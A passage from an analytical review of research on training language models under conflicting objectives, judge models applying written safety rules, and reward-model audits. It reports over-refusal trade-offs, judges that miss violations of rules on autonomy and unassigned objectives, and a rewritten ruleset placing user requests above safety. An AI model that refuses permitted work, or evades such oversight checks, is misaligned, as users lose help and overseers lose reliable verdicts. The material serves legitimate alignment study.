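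Chen and colleagues say the lower rates are expected, because RACO gives up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness and the judge prioritises harmlessness. But the lower rates occurred in the settings where developers had put at least half the weight on harmlessness, so some of them might prefer the rival methods.

### Training one objective after another

If opposing gradients cause the trade-off, they should also appear when developers train for one objective and then another. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two objectives from each of four datasets, in both orders. The table shows how well the model kept its preferences on the objective it learned first. A figure of 50% means no overall change from the original model, and higher figures mean more preference pairs moved in the right direction.

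| Dataset | Learned first | Learned second | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
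| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Models stayed harmless after helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF but lost some of their harmlessness on HH-RLHF. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this difference to the strength of the training signal, since the average reward gap after harmlessness training was 14.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.9 on HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback, training for either objective also improved the other.

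The average reward gap hid some of the damage. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training in PKU-SafeRLHF, the average gap for helpfulness nearly doubled, from 0.62 to 1.23, while accuracy fell by ten points. A few pairs with very large gaps can raise the average while many others get worse. In HH-RLHF, the same training order weakened the model's preference on most helpfulness pairs, especially those where it had been strongest.

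During the second stage, Bhandari and colleagues compared the current gradient with the gradient for the earlier objective. The average cosine similarities ranged from −0.007 to 0.028, where −1 would mean that the gradients were exactly opposed and 0 that they were at right angles. The researchers conclude that direct opposition is unlikely to be the main cause of the losses, and suggest gradual drift or unequal signal strength instead.

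The evidence for this is suggestive, as they acknowledge. They compared gradients only for the small set of added parameters they trained, at five to eight points per run. Gradients from small batches are also noisy, and noise moves the cosine towards zero even if the underlying gradients oppose each other. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about explaining RACO's gains. Sequential training stops using the earlier objective's data, so continuing to train on both objectives might prevent much of the loss without adjusting the gradients.

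### Discarding conflicts or seeking them out

Reinforcement learning offers another way to handle conflicts, because the policy writes several responses to each prompt and training can ignore some of them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, build on a method that standardises each reward within the group. A response gets a positive value on an objective if it is better than the group's average, and a negative one if it is worse. GD2PO's stricter filter removes any response with a positive value on one objective and a negative value on another. Suppose the policy writes A, B and C once each:

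| | A, refusal | B, general guidance | C, exact dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness value | −1.34 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| Harmlessness value | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
| Average, without the filter | −0.18 | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| Average, with the filter | Removed | 0.33 | Removed |

The method keeps only B. It also scales each prompt's update by the share of responses it kept, which reduces B's value to 0.11. A milder filter, which measures how much of the two values cancels out, would also remove A and C at the setting the researchers used.

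In this example the filter leads to a sensible compromise, but if the policy had written only A and C, the filter would have removed both. The policy would then have learned nothing from the prompt and kept giving the exact dose as often as before. This is a serious drawback when no good compromise exists, because the filter then removes the evidence that safety should take priority.

Liu and colleagues trained two models on ordinary prompts with one reward model for usefulness and another for harmlessness. With the strict filter, the average score over three test sets rose from 5.60 to 5.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.76 to 5.81 for Llama-3.2-3B. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, Llama's harmlessness score was 6.89 with the filter and 6.90 with the simplest method, which adds the rewards together. The researchers report no spread across repeated runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

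The warning from Vu and colleagues against excluding conflict pairs comes from a setting where training used labelled pairs. Their method, OGC-DPO, chooses which labels to buy. It treats every combination of a pair and an objective as a separate question, and gives it the score

$$|q-p_k|\times\text{novelty}$$

where q is the policy's current chance of preferring the first response and p_k is an estimate of the chance that objective k favours it. Novelty is high if earlier labels for that objective haven't already taught the policy something similar. A label is informative if it would probably contradict the policy and teach it something new.

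Conflict pairs tend to score highly because the policy can't match the preferences of both objectives. Suppose the probability that C is preferred to B is 0.9 under the helpfulness objective and 0.1 under the harmlessness objective. The policy's own probability must then differ from at least one of these by 0.4 or more. If it is 0.5, it differs from each by 0.4. If it is 0.8, it differs from the helpfulness figure by 0.1 but from the harmlessness figure by 0.7.

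The researchers trained three models on three datasets with 1,800 labels each. When they excluded conflict pairs and spent the same budget on other pairs, the average reward fell in all nine settings. The largest drops were on PKU-SafeRLHF, for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B. Without the exclusion, conflict pairs made up 50–60% of the pairs chosen from PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% from UltraFeedback and 58–80% from HelpSteer. OGC-DPO outperformed random selection most clearly on PKU-SafeRLHF, where Qwen's average reward was 10.72 instead of 9.37. On HelpSteer, Qwen's average reward was 69.55 instead of 69.46, a difference within the variation between evaluation runs.

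The score works poorly on pairs where no compromise is possible. Even after the policy has found the best balance, it still conflicts with one objective, and only the novelty term stops the method from selecting these pairs again. The method can also request a helpfulness label for B and C without the harmlessness label. The policy would then learn to prefer C, with no harmlessness label on that pair to counter this.

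### Rewriting the prompts

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to the prompts. The researchers took safety prompts and helpfulness prompts from separate datasets and had a model write 16, 32 or 64 responses to each. On the safety prompts, over 30% of responses got the lowest possible helpfulness score, and writing more responses didn't improve the distribution of scores. The researchers then trained Llama-3 on the best and worst responses for both kinds of prompt together. The trained model was harmless more than 99% of the time, but its helpfulness win rate stayed between 53% and 54% however many responses they had sampled.

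Their method, MORA, rewrites a prompt so that a response can do well on both objectives:

1. Find prompts on which the model's answers are safe but unhelpful, or the reverse.
2. Use a language model to combine each one with a request of the other kind, in several versions.
3. Have the policy answer every version, and keep those that produce both acceptable and unacceptable responses.
4. For safety, pair the most helpful safe response with the least helpful unsafe one, and choose the version with the largest difference in helpfulness.

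Llama-3 trained on this data for harmlessness and helpfulness together scored 96.5% on harmlessness and 79.1% on helpfulness. Ordinary DPO scored 56.2% and 71.1%. Among the other methods that scored at least 94% on harmlessness, the highest helpfulness score was 70.1%.

These are large gains, but MORA changes the question and leaves the original conflict unresolved. If a parent asks only for the exact dose and doesn't give the child's weight, there is still no answer that is both complete and safe. Training on a longer question, such as one that also asks how to read the dosing table, may teach the policy to offer response D to both the longer question and the original, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this directly. They measured harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary ones. A policy can do well on both by refusing the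 harmful requests and answering the ordinary ones, without balancing the two goals in a single answer.

MORA mostly creates pairs in which safety and helpfulness don't conflict, because the chosen response will usually be both safer and more helpful than the rejected one. Such pairs can teach the policy what a good compromise looks like, but they can't teach it to give up helpfulness when safety requires it.

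### Do the scoring models share the conflict?

Several of these studies judge their results with the same kind of signal that they used for training:

| Study | Source of training preferences | Source of final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, safety experiment | PKU-SafeRLHF labels | Judge models released with BeaverTails, a related safety dataset, and GPT-5.1 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Labels from four datasets | Held-out labels from the same datasets |
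| Liu and colleagues | Two reward models | The same two reward models |
| Vu and colleagues | Reward models | The same reward models, and GPT-4o |

This is a fair test of whether a method optimises the scores it receives, but not of whether those scores are right. Suppose the annotators overlooked the missing weight, so the cost model gives C a cost of 0.5 instead of 4. Under a limit of 1, the policy always gives the exact dose. When evaluated with the same cost model, this policy scores as both more helpful and safer than one that gives B, so the method appears to have overcome the trade-off. Training a second cost model on other labels from the same annotators wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would probably have overlooked the missing weight there too.

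Using an independent judge is better, but a judge that picks one overall winner must also trade off the objectives. As with human labellers, its choice can depend on which objective its instructions put first. Vu and colleagues' method had the highest average reward in all nine settings but the highest GPT-4o win rate in only six.

Bhandari and colleagues measured the probability the policy assigned to fixed responses instead of using judge models. This keeps a judge's priorities from affecting the results, but it doesn't show what the policy would write. To find that out, people who know the safety rule would have to read the policy's new answers to questions like the parent's and count how many break the rule.

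## When written safety rules conflict

Developers often write down their safety rules and have a judge model apply them. Anyone can then inspect the rules. But written rules can conflict, just as preference labels can, and developers who rank the rules by priority still depend on the judge to identify which ones a response breaks.

### From rules to rewards

A judge model can check one rule at a time, with a formula combining the results, or it can read the whole list and give a single verdict.

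OpenAI researchers took the first approach in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They divided their safety policy into *propositions*, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains judgmental language that criticizes the user's request". A judge model answers yes or no to each one, and the probability it gives to "yes" contributes to the reward. Ranking rules determine which propositions make a response better or worse, depending on whether the policy calls for a hard refusal, a safe refusal or compliance. The policy therefore has to settle the choice between helping and refusing before scoring starts. The researchers used a judge trained only to be helpful because it identified disallowed content more precisely.

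A weighted sum is a simple way to combine such probabilities. For the fever responses, it might look like this:

| Proposition | Weight | A, refusal | B, general guidance | C, exact dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a dose without knowing the child's weight | −4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Declines to help | −1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Criticises the user | −1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | | −1.13 | −0.35 | −2.46 |

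General guidance ranks first and the exact dose (C) ranks last. But if the judge had put the chance that C breaks the dose rule at 0.05 instead of 0.60, C's total would be −0.26 and it would rank first, because a heavy weight on a rule has little effect when the judge overlooks the violation.

A judge can also produce scores for rules that have nothing to do with the response. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) used Llama 3 70B to rate responses against many safety rules. When asked for a score between 0 and 1, the model mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1, so the researchers instead asked whether the response followed the rule and used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This caused trouble when the rule was irrelevant, such as a rule about animal protection applied to a conversation about cybercrime. The researchers therefore subtracted the probability of "No" from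 that of "Yes". If an irrelevant rule gets 3% for "Yes" and 1% for "No", the difference is only 0.02, while a relevant rule with 75% and 25% has the same ratio but a difference of 0.50.

### Priority orders

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, ranks rules instead of weighting them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* acknowledges that the company's objectives, such as empowering users and preventing serious harm, sometimes conflict, and says that a "chain of command" balances them. Each rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level takes precedence. For example, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a hard safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, while a user's request to be roasted generally overrides a lower-ranked rule against abuse.

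Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, condensed the September 2025 version into 57 short rules, spread over five levels:

| Level | Number of rules | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 20 | Nobody |
| System | 3 | OpenAI, through a system message |
| Developer | 1 | A developer building on the model, but not a user |
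| User | 15 | A developer or a user, explicitly |
| Guideline | 18 | A developer or a user, explicitly or through context |

The rule that matters most to the parent is to give information without giving regulated advice. It is the only developer-level rule, so a parent can't switch it off by insisting on an exact dose, but a company that builds a medical app on the model can. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is also hierarchical, but Liao and colleagues preferred the Model Spec for their tests because the Model Spec has a more explicit hierarchy and clearer rule headings.

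The levels don't rank every pair of rules. The 57 rules form 1,596 pairs, and in 451 of them (28%) both rules are on the same level. Most of these 451 pairs will rarely conflict, but 190 of them are pairs of root rules. If two root rules conflict, the levels alone don't determine which takes priority.

Even a strict ranking settles a conflict only if the judge decides that both rules apply. Suppose the parent asks for an exact dose and nothing else. If the judge classifies response C as regulated advice, the developer-level rule overrides the parent's instruction, and C loses. If the judge classifies C as general information, only the parent's instruction applies, and C wins under the same ranking.

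If the judge recognises the violation 60% of the time and labels B and C accordingly, a reward model trained on those labels learns to score B only 0.41 higher than C, even though the developers meant the rule to be absolute for every user.

Models don't always follow a ranking of values, even when it is in their instructions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, then put each model's own ranking in its instructions and had it choose between actions in moral dilemmas. A few small models followed their rankings slightly better with these instructions, but many followed them less closely, including all the Claude models. The models had no obvious reason to reject rankings they had produced themselves. The researchers cite earlier work in which similar instructions improved alignment by about 23%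 with three values but only 4% with six. The models in *Mind the Gap* were choosing actions rather than judging rule violations, so the study is only indirect evidence about judges.

### Questions that force a trade-off

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for conflicts in written rules by generating a very large number of difficult requests:

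1. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs from it.
2. Three reasoning models wrote a user request for each pair that the assistant couldn't answer without trading one value against the other.
3. For each request, the models also wrote two more pointed versions, each from a user who clearly favoured one of the values.
4. The researchers removed refusals and incomplete requests, which left over 410,000. From these they selected 300,000 that were different enough to draw different behaviour from models.

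One user, about to present to a company's board, asks for a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each of the two values in a request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible strategies from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and a classifier matched each answer to a point on the scale. The standard deviation of the twelve scores was calculated for each value, and the larger of the two is the disagreement score. If half the models score 1 on a value and half score 5, the standard deviation is 2. The researchers counted a disagreement score of 1.5 or more as high. A score that high means at least two models were three or more points apart, because a standard deviation can't exceed half the range. Most of the models differed substantially on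 more than 70,000 requests.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether disagreement points to problems in the rules. They had three judge models check answers from five OpenAI models against the full Model Spec, and flagged an answer if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one of five answers flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
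| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five answers failed 4.6 times as often on requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as on the random sample. When the researchers sorted requests by level of disagreement, the rate rose more than 13-fold, from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end. The paper's claim that high disagreement means 5 to 13 times as many frequent violations comes from these two comparisons.

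Disagreement between the OpenAI models is a good way to find requests on which models break the rules, but it is weaker evidence that the rules contradict each other. Most of the increase in the table comes from flags becoming more common in general. Among requests with at least one flagged answer, all five answers failed 4.6% of the time in the random sample and 6.2% of the time when the OpenAI models disagreed. The researchers argue that if five very different answers all fail, the fault probably lies in the rules, but a sixth answer might still satisfy them all.

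The examples are more persuasive. In some, answering a request for sensitive information violated safety rules, but refusing violated the rule to assume that users have good intentions. In others, the rules gave too little guidance. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all the answers anyway.

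The judges often disagreed too. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, and the share of answers they flagged ranged from 35.5% for o3 to 48.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the curriculum because everything in it was true, and another failed it because of what it left out. If a flag from any one of the three judges had been enough to fail an answer, all five answers would have failed on 49.4% of the highest-disagreement requests instead of 9.7%.

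### The same rule, alone and in a list

A single judge can also reach different verdicts on the same answer depending on how many rules it checks at once. Liao and colleagues describe a parent who asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and wants a plain yes or no. The assistant calls it generally safe, gives a typical dose and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked this answer only against the rule on regulated advice, but found none when it checked the answer against all 57 rules, including that one.

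To measure how often this happens, the researchers tested six judge models on 500 conversations. About a third came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, another third from the requests generated by Zhang and colleagues, and the rest from WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected AI behaviour. Most of the test is therefore harder than ordinary use. The rules had no ranking in the main experiment. For each conversation, the judge answered yes, no or unsure in two ways:

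- It read one rule and decided whether the response broke it, with a separate call for each of the 57 rules.
- It read all 57 rules, gave a verdict on each, and then gave a verdict on the whole list.

The researchers repeated every call five times. They found a statistically significant shift between the two settings for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules (64.9% to 78.9%), depending on the judge. Nearly all the shifts were towards leniency, meaning that judges found fewer violations of a rule when it was part of the full list.

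Many of the largest shifts concerned style, such as being concise or warm. But verdicts were also more lenient on root rules, including the rules on preventing imminent harm and staying within an agreed scope of autonomy. All six judges were more lenient on the rule against pursuing objectives the model wasn't given. For some rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors, the test contained almost no violations, so the lack of a significant shift there isn't reassuring.

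Liao and colleagues also measured inconsistency for the list as a whole. If breaking any rule breaks the list, the verdict on the whole list should be

$$Y_C(s) = \max_i\, Y_{c_i}(s)$$

where "yes" counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. The right side is the most serious verdict on any single rule. A judge is inconsistent on a conversation if the two sides differ. With the rule verdicts from the same call, this almost never happened, so the judges could combine their own verdicts correctly. With the verdicts from separate calls, the judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and on 40–80% when it had all 57.

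### Three attempts to make judges consistent

The researchers first tried improving the prompt. They compared one that simply asked for a verdict with one that encouraged the judge to go through every rule and one that required it to write a verdict for each rule. The table shows the share of conversations with inconsistent verdicts.

| Judge | Simple | Encouraged | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
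| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that prompting isn't a reliable fix, mainly because forcing written verdicts made two judges worse. Gentle encouragement didn't make any judge worse, but it left at least 38% of the verdicts inconsistent.

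Adding the Model Spec's ranking to the prompt made three judges more consistent and two less consistent, with no clear change for the sixth. When the researchers then ignored missed violations of all rules below the root level, every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of conversations.

The second remedy was to train Gemma with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The researchers rewarded Gemma when its verdict on the whole list of rules matched its separate verdicts on the individual rules. Inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole list but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, and its reasoning was longer. The same training made the smaller Qwen3-8B more consistent, but afterwards it almost always answered that the response broke the rules.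 Such a judge is useless for training a policy because it gives good and bad responses the same score.

The researchers could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the verdict on the list. They acknowledge this and ask developers to make the choice openly.

The third remedy, RuleForge, rewrites the rules without changing the judge. One AI agent invents conversations that get different verdicts under different readings of the rules. Another revises the rules to reduce the ambiguity and is penalized for departing from their original intent. The researchers ran it ten times and kept the two rulesets with the highest training reward. On new conversations, 17.8% and 21.4% of verdicts went from inconsistent to consistent under these rulesets, while about 4% became inconsistent.

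The two rulesets gained different priority orders. One puts the user's explicit instructions first and the safety and legal rules second, while the other puts the safety and legal rules above everything else. Under the first, a user's explicit request for something dangerous takes priority over safety. RuleForge penalised neither ruleset for changing the original intent, and Liao and colleagues considered both valid readings of the original list, which had no order. They stress that people should check the revised rules and choose the hierarchy themselves. Without that check, a developer could adopt the first ruleset because its verdicts are more consistent, and so rank safety below user instructions.

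### How much could be false alarms?

Separate checks give a judge 57 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a harmless response 2% of the time on each rule, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{57} \approx 68\%$$

A judge that read the whole list and correctly found nothing wrong would then contradict its separate verdicts on about two thirds of harmless responses. The effect grows quickly with the length of the list:

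| False alarm rate per rule | 2 rules | 10 rules | 57 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 44% |
| 2% | 4% | 18% | 68% |
| 3% | 6% | 26% | 82% |

The last column covers almost the same range as the 40–80% that Liao and colleagues observed. The first column is too low, since they found 10–30% inconsistency with only two rules. Some rules probably cause far more disagreement than others. Accumulated errors could still explain much of the growth in inconsistency, so it isn't good evidence on its own that longer lists change how judges read a rule.

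Liao and colleagues tested a related explanation, that judges answer randomly. Repeated answers to the same question differed much less often than the verdict on the whole list differed from the verdicts on its individual rules, and they didn't differ much more often as the list grew. Replacing each verdict with the median of five also barely changed the inconsistency rate. If every call had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, taking the median would have cut that rate from 68% to less than half a percent. Random errors therefore can't be the main cause.

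But a judge can make the same mistake every time. If it always rates a certain harmless answer as too cold when checking the warmth rule alone, all five verdicts will agree, and taking the median won't correct the error. If such consistent false alarms occurred on 2% of rule checks, independently across the rules, they would still affect 68% of harmless responses.

Comparing individual rules is more informative because it sets two verdicts on the same rule side by side, so errors can't add up across the list. If the surrounding list didn't affect how judges applied each rule, the two violation rates should be about equal. They differed significantly for most rules, so the list does change the verdicts.

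This comparison still can't reveal which verdict is right. Imagine 100 responses that break a rule and 100 that don't:

| | Violations caught, alone | Violations caught, in the list | False alarms, alone | False alarms, in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 95 | 90 | 20 | 3 |
| Second judge | 95 | 73 | 5 | 5 |

Both judges flag 22 fewer responses when they read the whole list. The first mostly stops raising false alarms, while the second misses 22 more violations. The Model Spec doesn't come with correct answers, so Liao and colleagues had none to check against, and their results are consistent with either judge.

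False alarms can weaken the training signal when each rule is checked separately. Suppose a response loses one point if any rule check flags it. Without false alarms, the reward gap between a harmless response and a dangerous one would be 1. With a 2% false alarm rate on each of 57 rules, the harmless response loses 0.68 points on average, and the average gap shrinks to 0.32. A judge that reads the whole list, raises no false alarms and catches only 60% of dangerous responses would give a larger average gap of 0.60. But the policy would get no penalty for the other 40%, and it could learn to produce them if they were always the same kind of response.

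False alarms could also explain part of what happened to Qwen3-8B. When the judge answered that a response broke the rules, its training reward was the estimated chance that at least one separate check would flag a violation. On a harmless response with a 2% false alarm rate per rule, that answer earns 0.68 on average, while the correct answer earns at most 0.32. Training would then push the judge to repeat its false alarms. Gemma kept giving a mix of verdicts, so this effect didn't dominate in every case.

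### When context should change a verdict

Some of the leniency is probably correct. Lawyers read a statute as a whole and prefer interpretations under which its parts don't contradict each other. The list contains a rule to be concise, another to be thorough and a third to fit the length to what the user wants. A judge given only the first rule may flag a long answer that the user asked for, but has good reason to accept it when given all three. In such cases the consistency formula is wrong because it treats every rule as having no exceptions.

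This argument is much weaker for safety rules. A request for a warm tone gives a judge no reason to overlook a dangerous dose. The published examples also don't look like careful reading of one rule in light of another. In one, a passenger who had been drinking asked whether to take over from a drunker driver, and the assistant told her to switch seats immediately. When GPT-OSS-120B checked only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, it found a violation. When it checked the whole list, it dismissed that rule in two short sentences, saying that the advice encouraged safety, and cited no other rule. Liao and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common such cases are. But the trained Gemma model's longer reasoning also suggests that judges check each rule less closely when there are many.

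Developers could test whether a judge becomes lenient because the list of rules is long or because of what the other rules mean. They could surround a safety rule with unrelated rules, such as those on accents and audio tests. If the judge becomes just as lenient as it did with the original list, the length is responsible. They would also need responses that people have already checked, including some that clearly break the safety rule, to count missed violations and false alarms separately.

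If the judge misses violations when given a long list of rules, developers can check the most important safety rules in separate calls and include any exceptions in the text of each rule. For example, if the dose rule included the second parent's exception, the judge would have the context it needs without reading 56 other rules. But if each check had a 2% false alarm rate, checking all 20 root rules this way would still flag a third of harmless responses. Keeping the total below 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.25% per rule.

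## Inferring dropped constraints from a reward model's choices

Developers can test whether a reward model still enforces a constraint without inspecting its internals. They give it pairs of responses, see which response in each pair it scores higher, and infer from many choices which constraints affect the scores. The method works even if the training data are missing or secret, but the result depends heavily on which pairs they use.

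Suppose a user wants to write to a former colleague and asks for her home address. One response gives the address, and another explains how to reach her through her employer. The first response is more helpful but breaches the colleague's privacy. A reward model that scores it higher may have no privacy constraint, or it may have one that is too weak to outweigh helpfulness in this case.

### Four findings that look alike

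Developers who see little sign of a privacy constraint in a reward model's choices could be looking at any of four situations:

| Finding | Pairs that differ only in privacy | Pairs where privacy opposes helpfulness | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the constraint | Picks the more private response about half the time | Picks the more helpful response | Add training pairs about privacy |
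| Helpfulness outweighs the constraint | Usually picks the more private response | Picks the more helpful response | Add labels that favour privacy in a conflict |
| The constraint applies only in some contexts | Depends on the context | Depends on the context | Add training pairs from the missing contexts |
| The test never opposed the constraint to anything | Any result | None in the test | Write a better test |

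A reward model makes the same choices on conflict pairs whether it never learned a privacy constraint or learned one that helpfulness always outweighs. The constraint counts as dropped in both cases, because privacy doesn't change the choice when helpfulness opposes it. But if the constraint is only outweighed, the reward model will still push a policy towards the more private of two equally helpful answers.

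A reward model can also have a strong privacy constraint for home addresses and none for medical records. Averaging over both would suggest a weak constraint everywhere. If the test contains no conflict pairs, developers cannot tell from it whether the model still favors privacy when privacy conflicts with another objective.

### High accuracy without the constraint

Suppose helpfulness and privacy favour the same response in 900 of 1,000 test pairs and different responses in the other 100, and the developers want the reward model to choose the response that protects privacy whenever the two conflict. A model that ignores privacy and always picks the more helpful response is right 90% of the time but wrong on all 100 conflicts. A model that errs at random on 10% of all pairs has the same overall accuracy, but it picks the response that protects privacy in about 90 of the 100 conflicts.

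If a is the overall accuracy and f is the share of conflict pairs, the accuracy on conflict pairs could be as low as

$$1-\frac{1-a}{f}$$

or zero, if this is negative. When 10% of pairs are conflict pairs, an overall accuracy of 95% guarantees only 50% on the conflicts, and 90% guarantees nothing.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) give a real example in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained small reward models on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, on the helpfulness part, or on both. Adding the helpfulness data seems to have barely affected their largest model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the same data it had trained on, which was 73.8% after harmlessness training and 73.2% after training on both parts. But on a separate test with dangerous requests, where the model should prefer a refusal, accuracy was 99.7% after harmlessness training and 69.0%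 after training on both.

### Finding the conflict pairs

A more informative test has five steps:

1. For each pair, have someone decide which response each constraint favours, considering that constraint alone.
2. Select the conflict pairs, along with pairs on which only one constraint has a preference.
3. Use a regression to estimate how strongly each constraint affects the reward model's choices.
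4. Check the estimates by editing one feature of a response or prompt at a time.
5. Compare the reward model's choices with human labels on the same pairs.

In the first step, the labellers shouldn't know which response the reward model or the original annotator preferred. If a judge model does the labelling, it should check each constraint in a separate call, since judges tend to become more lenient when given a long list of rules.

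Labelling mistakes cause more trouble here than in ordinary accuracy tests because real conflicts are rare. Suppose the helpfulness labels are perfect, but 5% of the privacy labels are wrong. Then 45 of the 900 pairs on which the objectives agree will look like conflicts, as will 95 of the 100 real conflicts. Nearly a third of the 140 selected pairs are therefore false conflicts, and a model that always protects privacy would seem to violate it on all 45. People should therefore check the selected pairs again.

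The number of conflict pairs also limits how strong the conclusion can be. If a reward model never scores the privacy-protecting response higher in 100 randomly chosen conflicts, it might still do so in up to about 3% of similar cases.

### Estimating each constraint's weight

Let $v_{ik}$ be the vote of constraint k on pair i. It is 1 if the constraint favours the first response, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. A logistic regression then predicts the reward model's choice from the votes:

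$$P(\text{the model prefers the first response in pair } i)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k \beta_k v_{ik}\Big)$$

The weight $\beta_k$ measures the influence of constraint k. The formula has no constant term because swapping the two responses reverses every vote and should also reverse the prediction.

This version works for judge models, which may reveal only their choices. For a reward model, it discards useful information. If the model picks the more helpful response in every pair, the regression can fit this perfectly by making the weight for helpfulness infinite, just as a single label calls for an infinite reward gap. It also can't tell an outweighed constraint from an unlearned one if the model makes the same choices either way. Developers who can see the scores should fit the reward gaps instead:

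$$r(x_i,y_{i1})-r(x_i,y_{i2})=\sum_k \beta_k v_{ik}+\varepsilon_i$$

The last term stands for everything that the votes don't explain.

Suppose a reward model's average score gap is 2 when helpfulness and privacy favour the same response, and 1 in favour of the more helpful response when they conflict. The two weights must then add up to 2 and differ by 1, so helpfulness has a weight of 1.5 and privacy 0.5. If a second model's average gap is 1.5 in both cases, its privacy weight is zero. Both models may choose the more helpful response in all 1,000 pairs, but privacy is outweighed in the first and has no measurable effect in the second.

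A privacy weight of 0.5 can also be an average of 1 for home addresses and 0 for medical records. To check this, developers can estimate a separate weight for each context. They need enough conflict pairs in each context, and they have to think of the relevant contexts in advance.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, used an early version of this method on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and tone. The researchers then fitted the scores of two public reward models with 435 million parameters each:

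$$r(x_i,y)=\alpha_i+\sum_k\beta_k\,t_k(x_i,y)+\varepsilon$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 if the response has feature k and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two responses in a pair have in common, including the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add to every score for a prompt. Subtracting one response's equation from the other's removes $\alpha_i$ and leaves a regression equation for the reward gap.

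One of the two models was trained on question answering, summaries and instructions, and the other was trained on HH-RLHF as well. The harmlessness coefficient was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, while the eloquence coefficient was 1.40 in the first and 0.81 in the second. In the second model, a harmless response therefore scores 2.09 points more than a harmful one whose other features are the same, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 89%.

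This is good evidence that the second model learned something about harmlessness, but the model could still prefer a harmful answer when harmlessness conflicts with another objective. The regression assumes that the effects of features add up and are the same for every prompt, so it would miss cases where a harmful answer is so useful that the usual penalty no longer matters. The labels are also uncertain. Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models label 1% of the data. The smaller models' harmlessness labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but some of their eloquence and tone labels were uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's. The drop in the eloquence coefficient may therefore depend on how GPT-4 Turbo labels eloquence.

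### Constraints that always occur together

If helpfulness and privacy favour the same response in every pair, their votes are identical and

$$\beta_H v_H+\beta_P v_P=(\beta_H+\beta_P)\,v_H$$

The data then determine only the sum of the weights. If the sum is 2, the weights could be 1.5 and 0.5, 2 and 0, or 0 and 2. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't narrow this down, because all three possibilities predict the same gaps. Developers have to write new pairs in which the constraints favour different responses, or in which both responses satisfy one constraint equally well.

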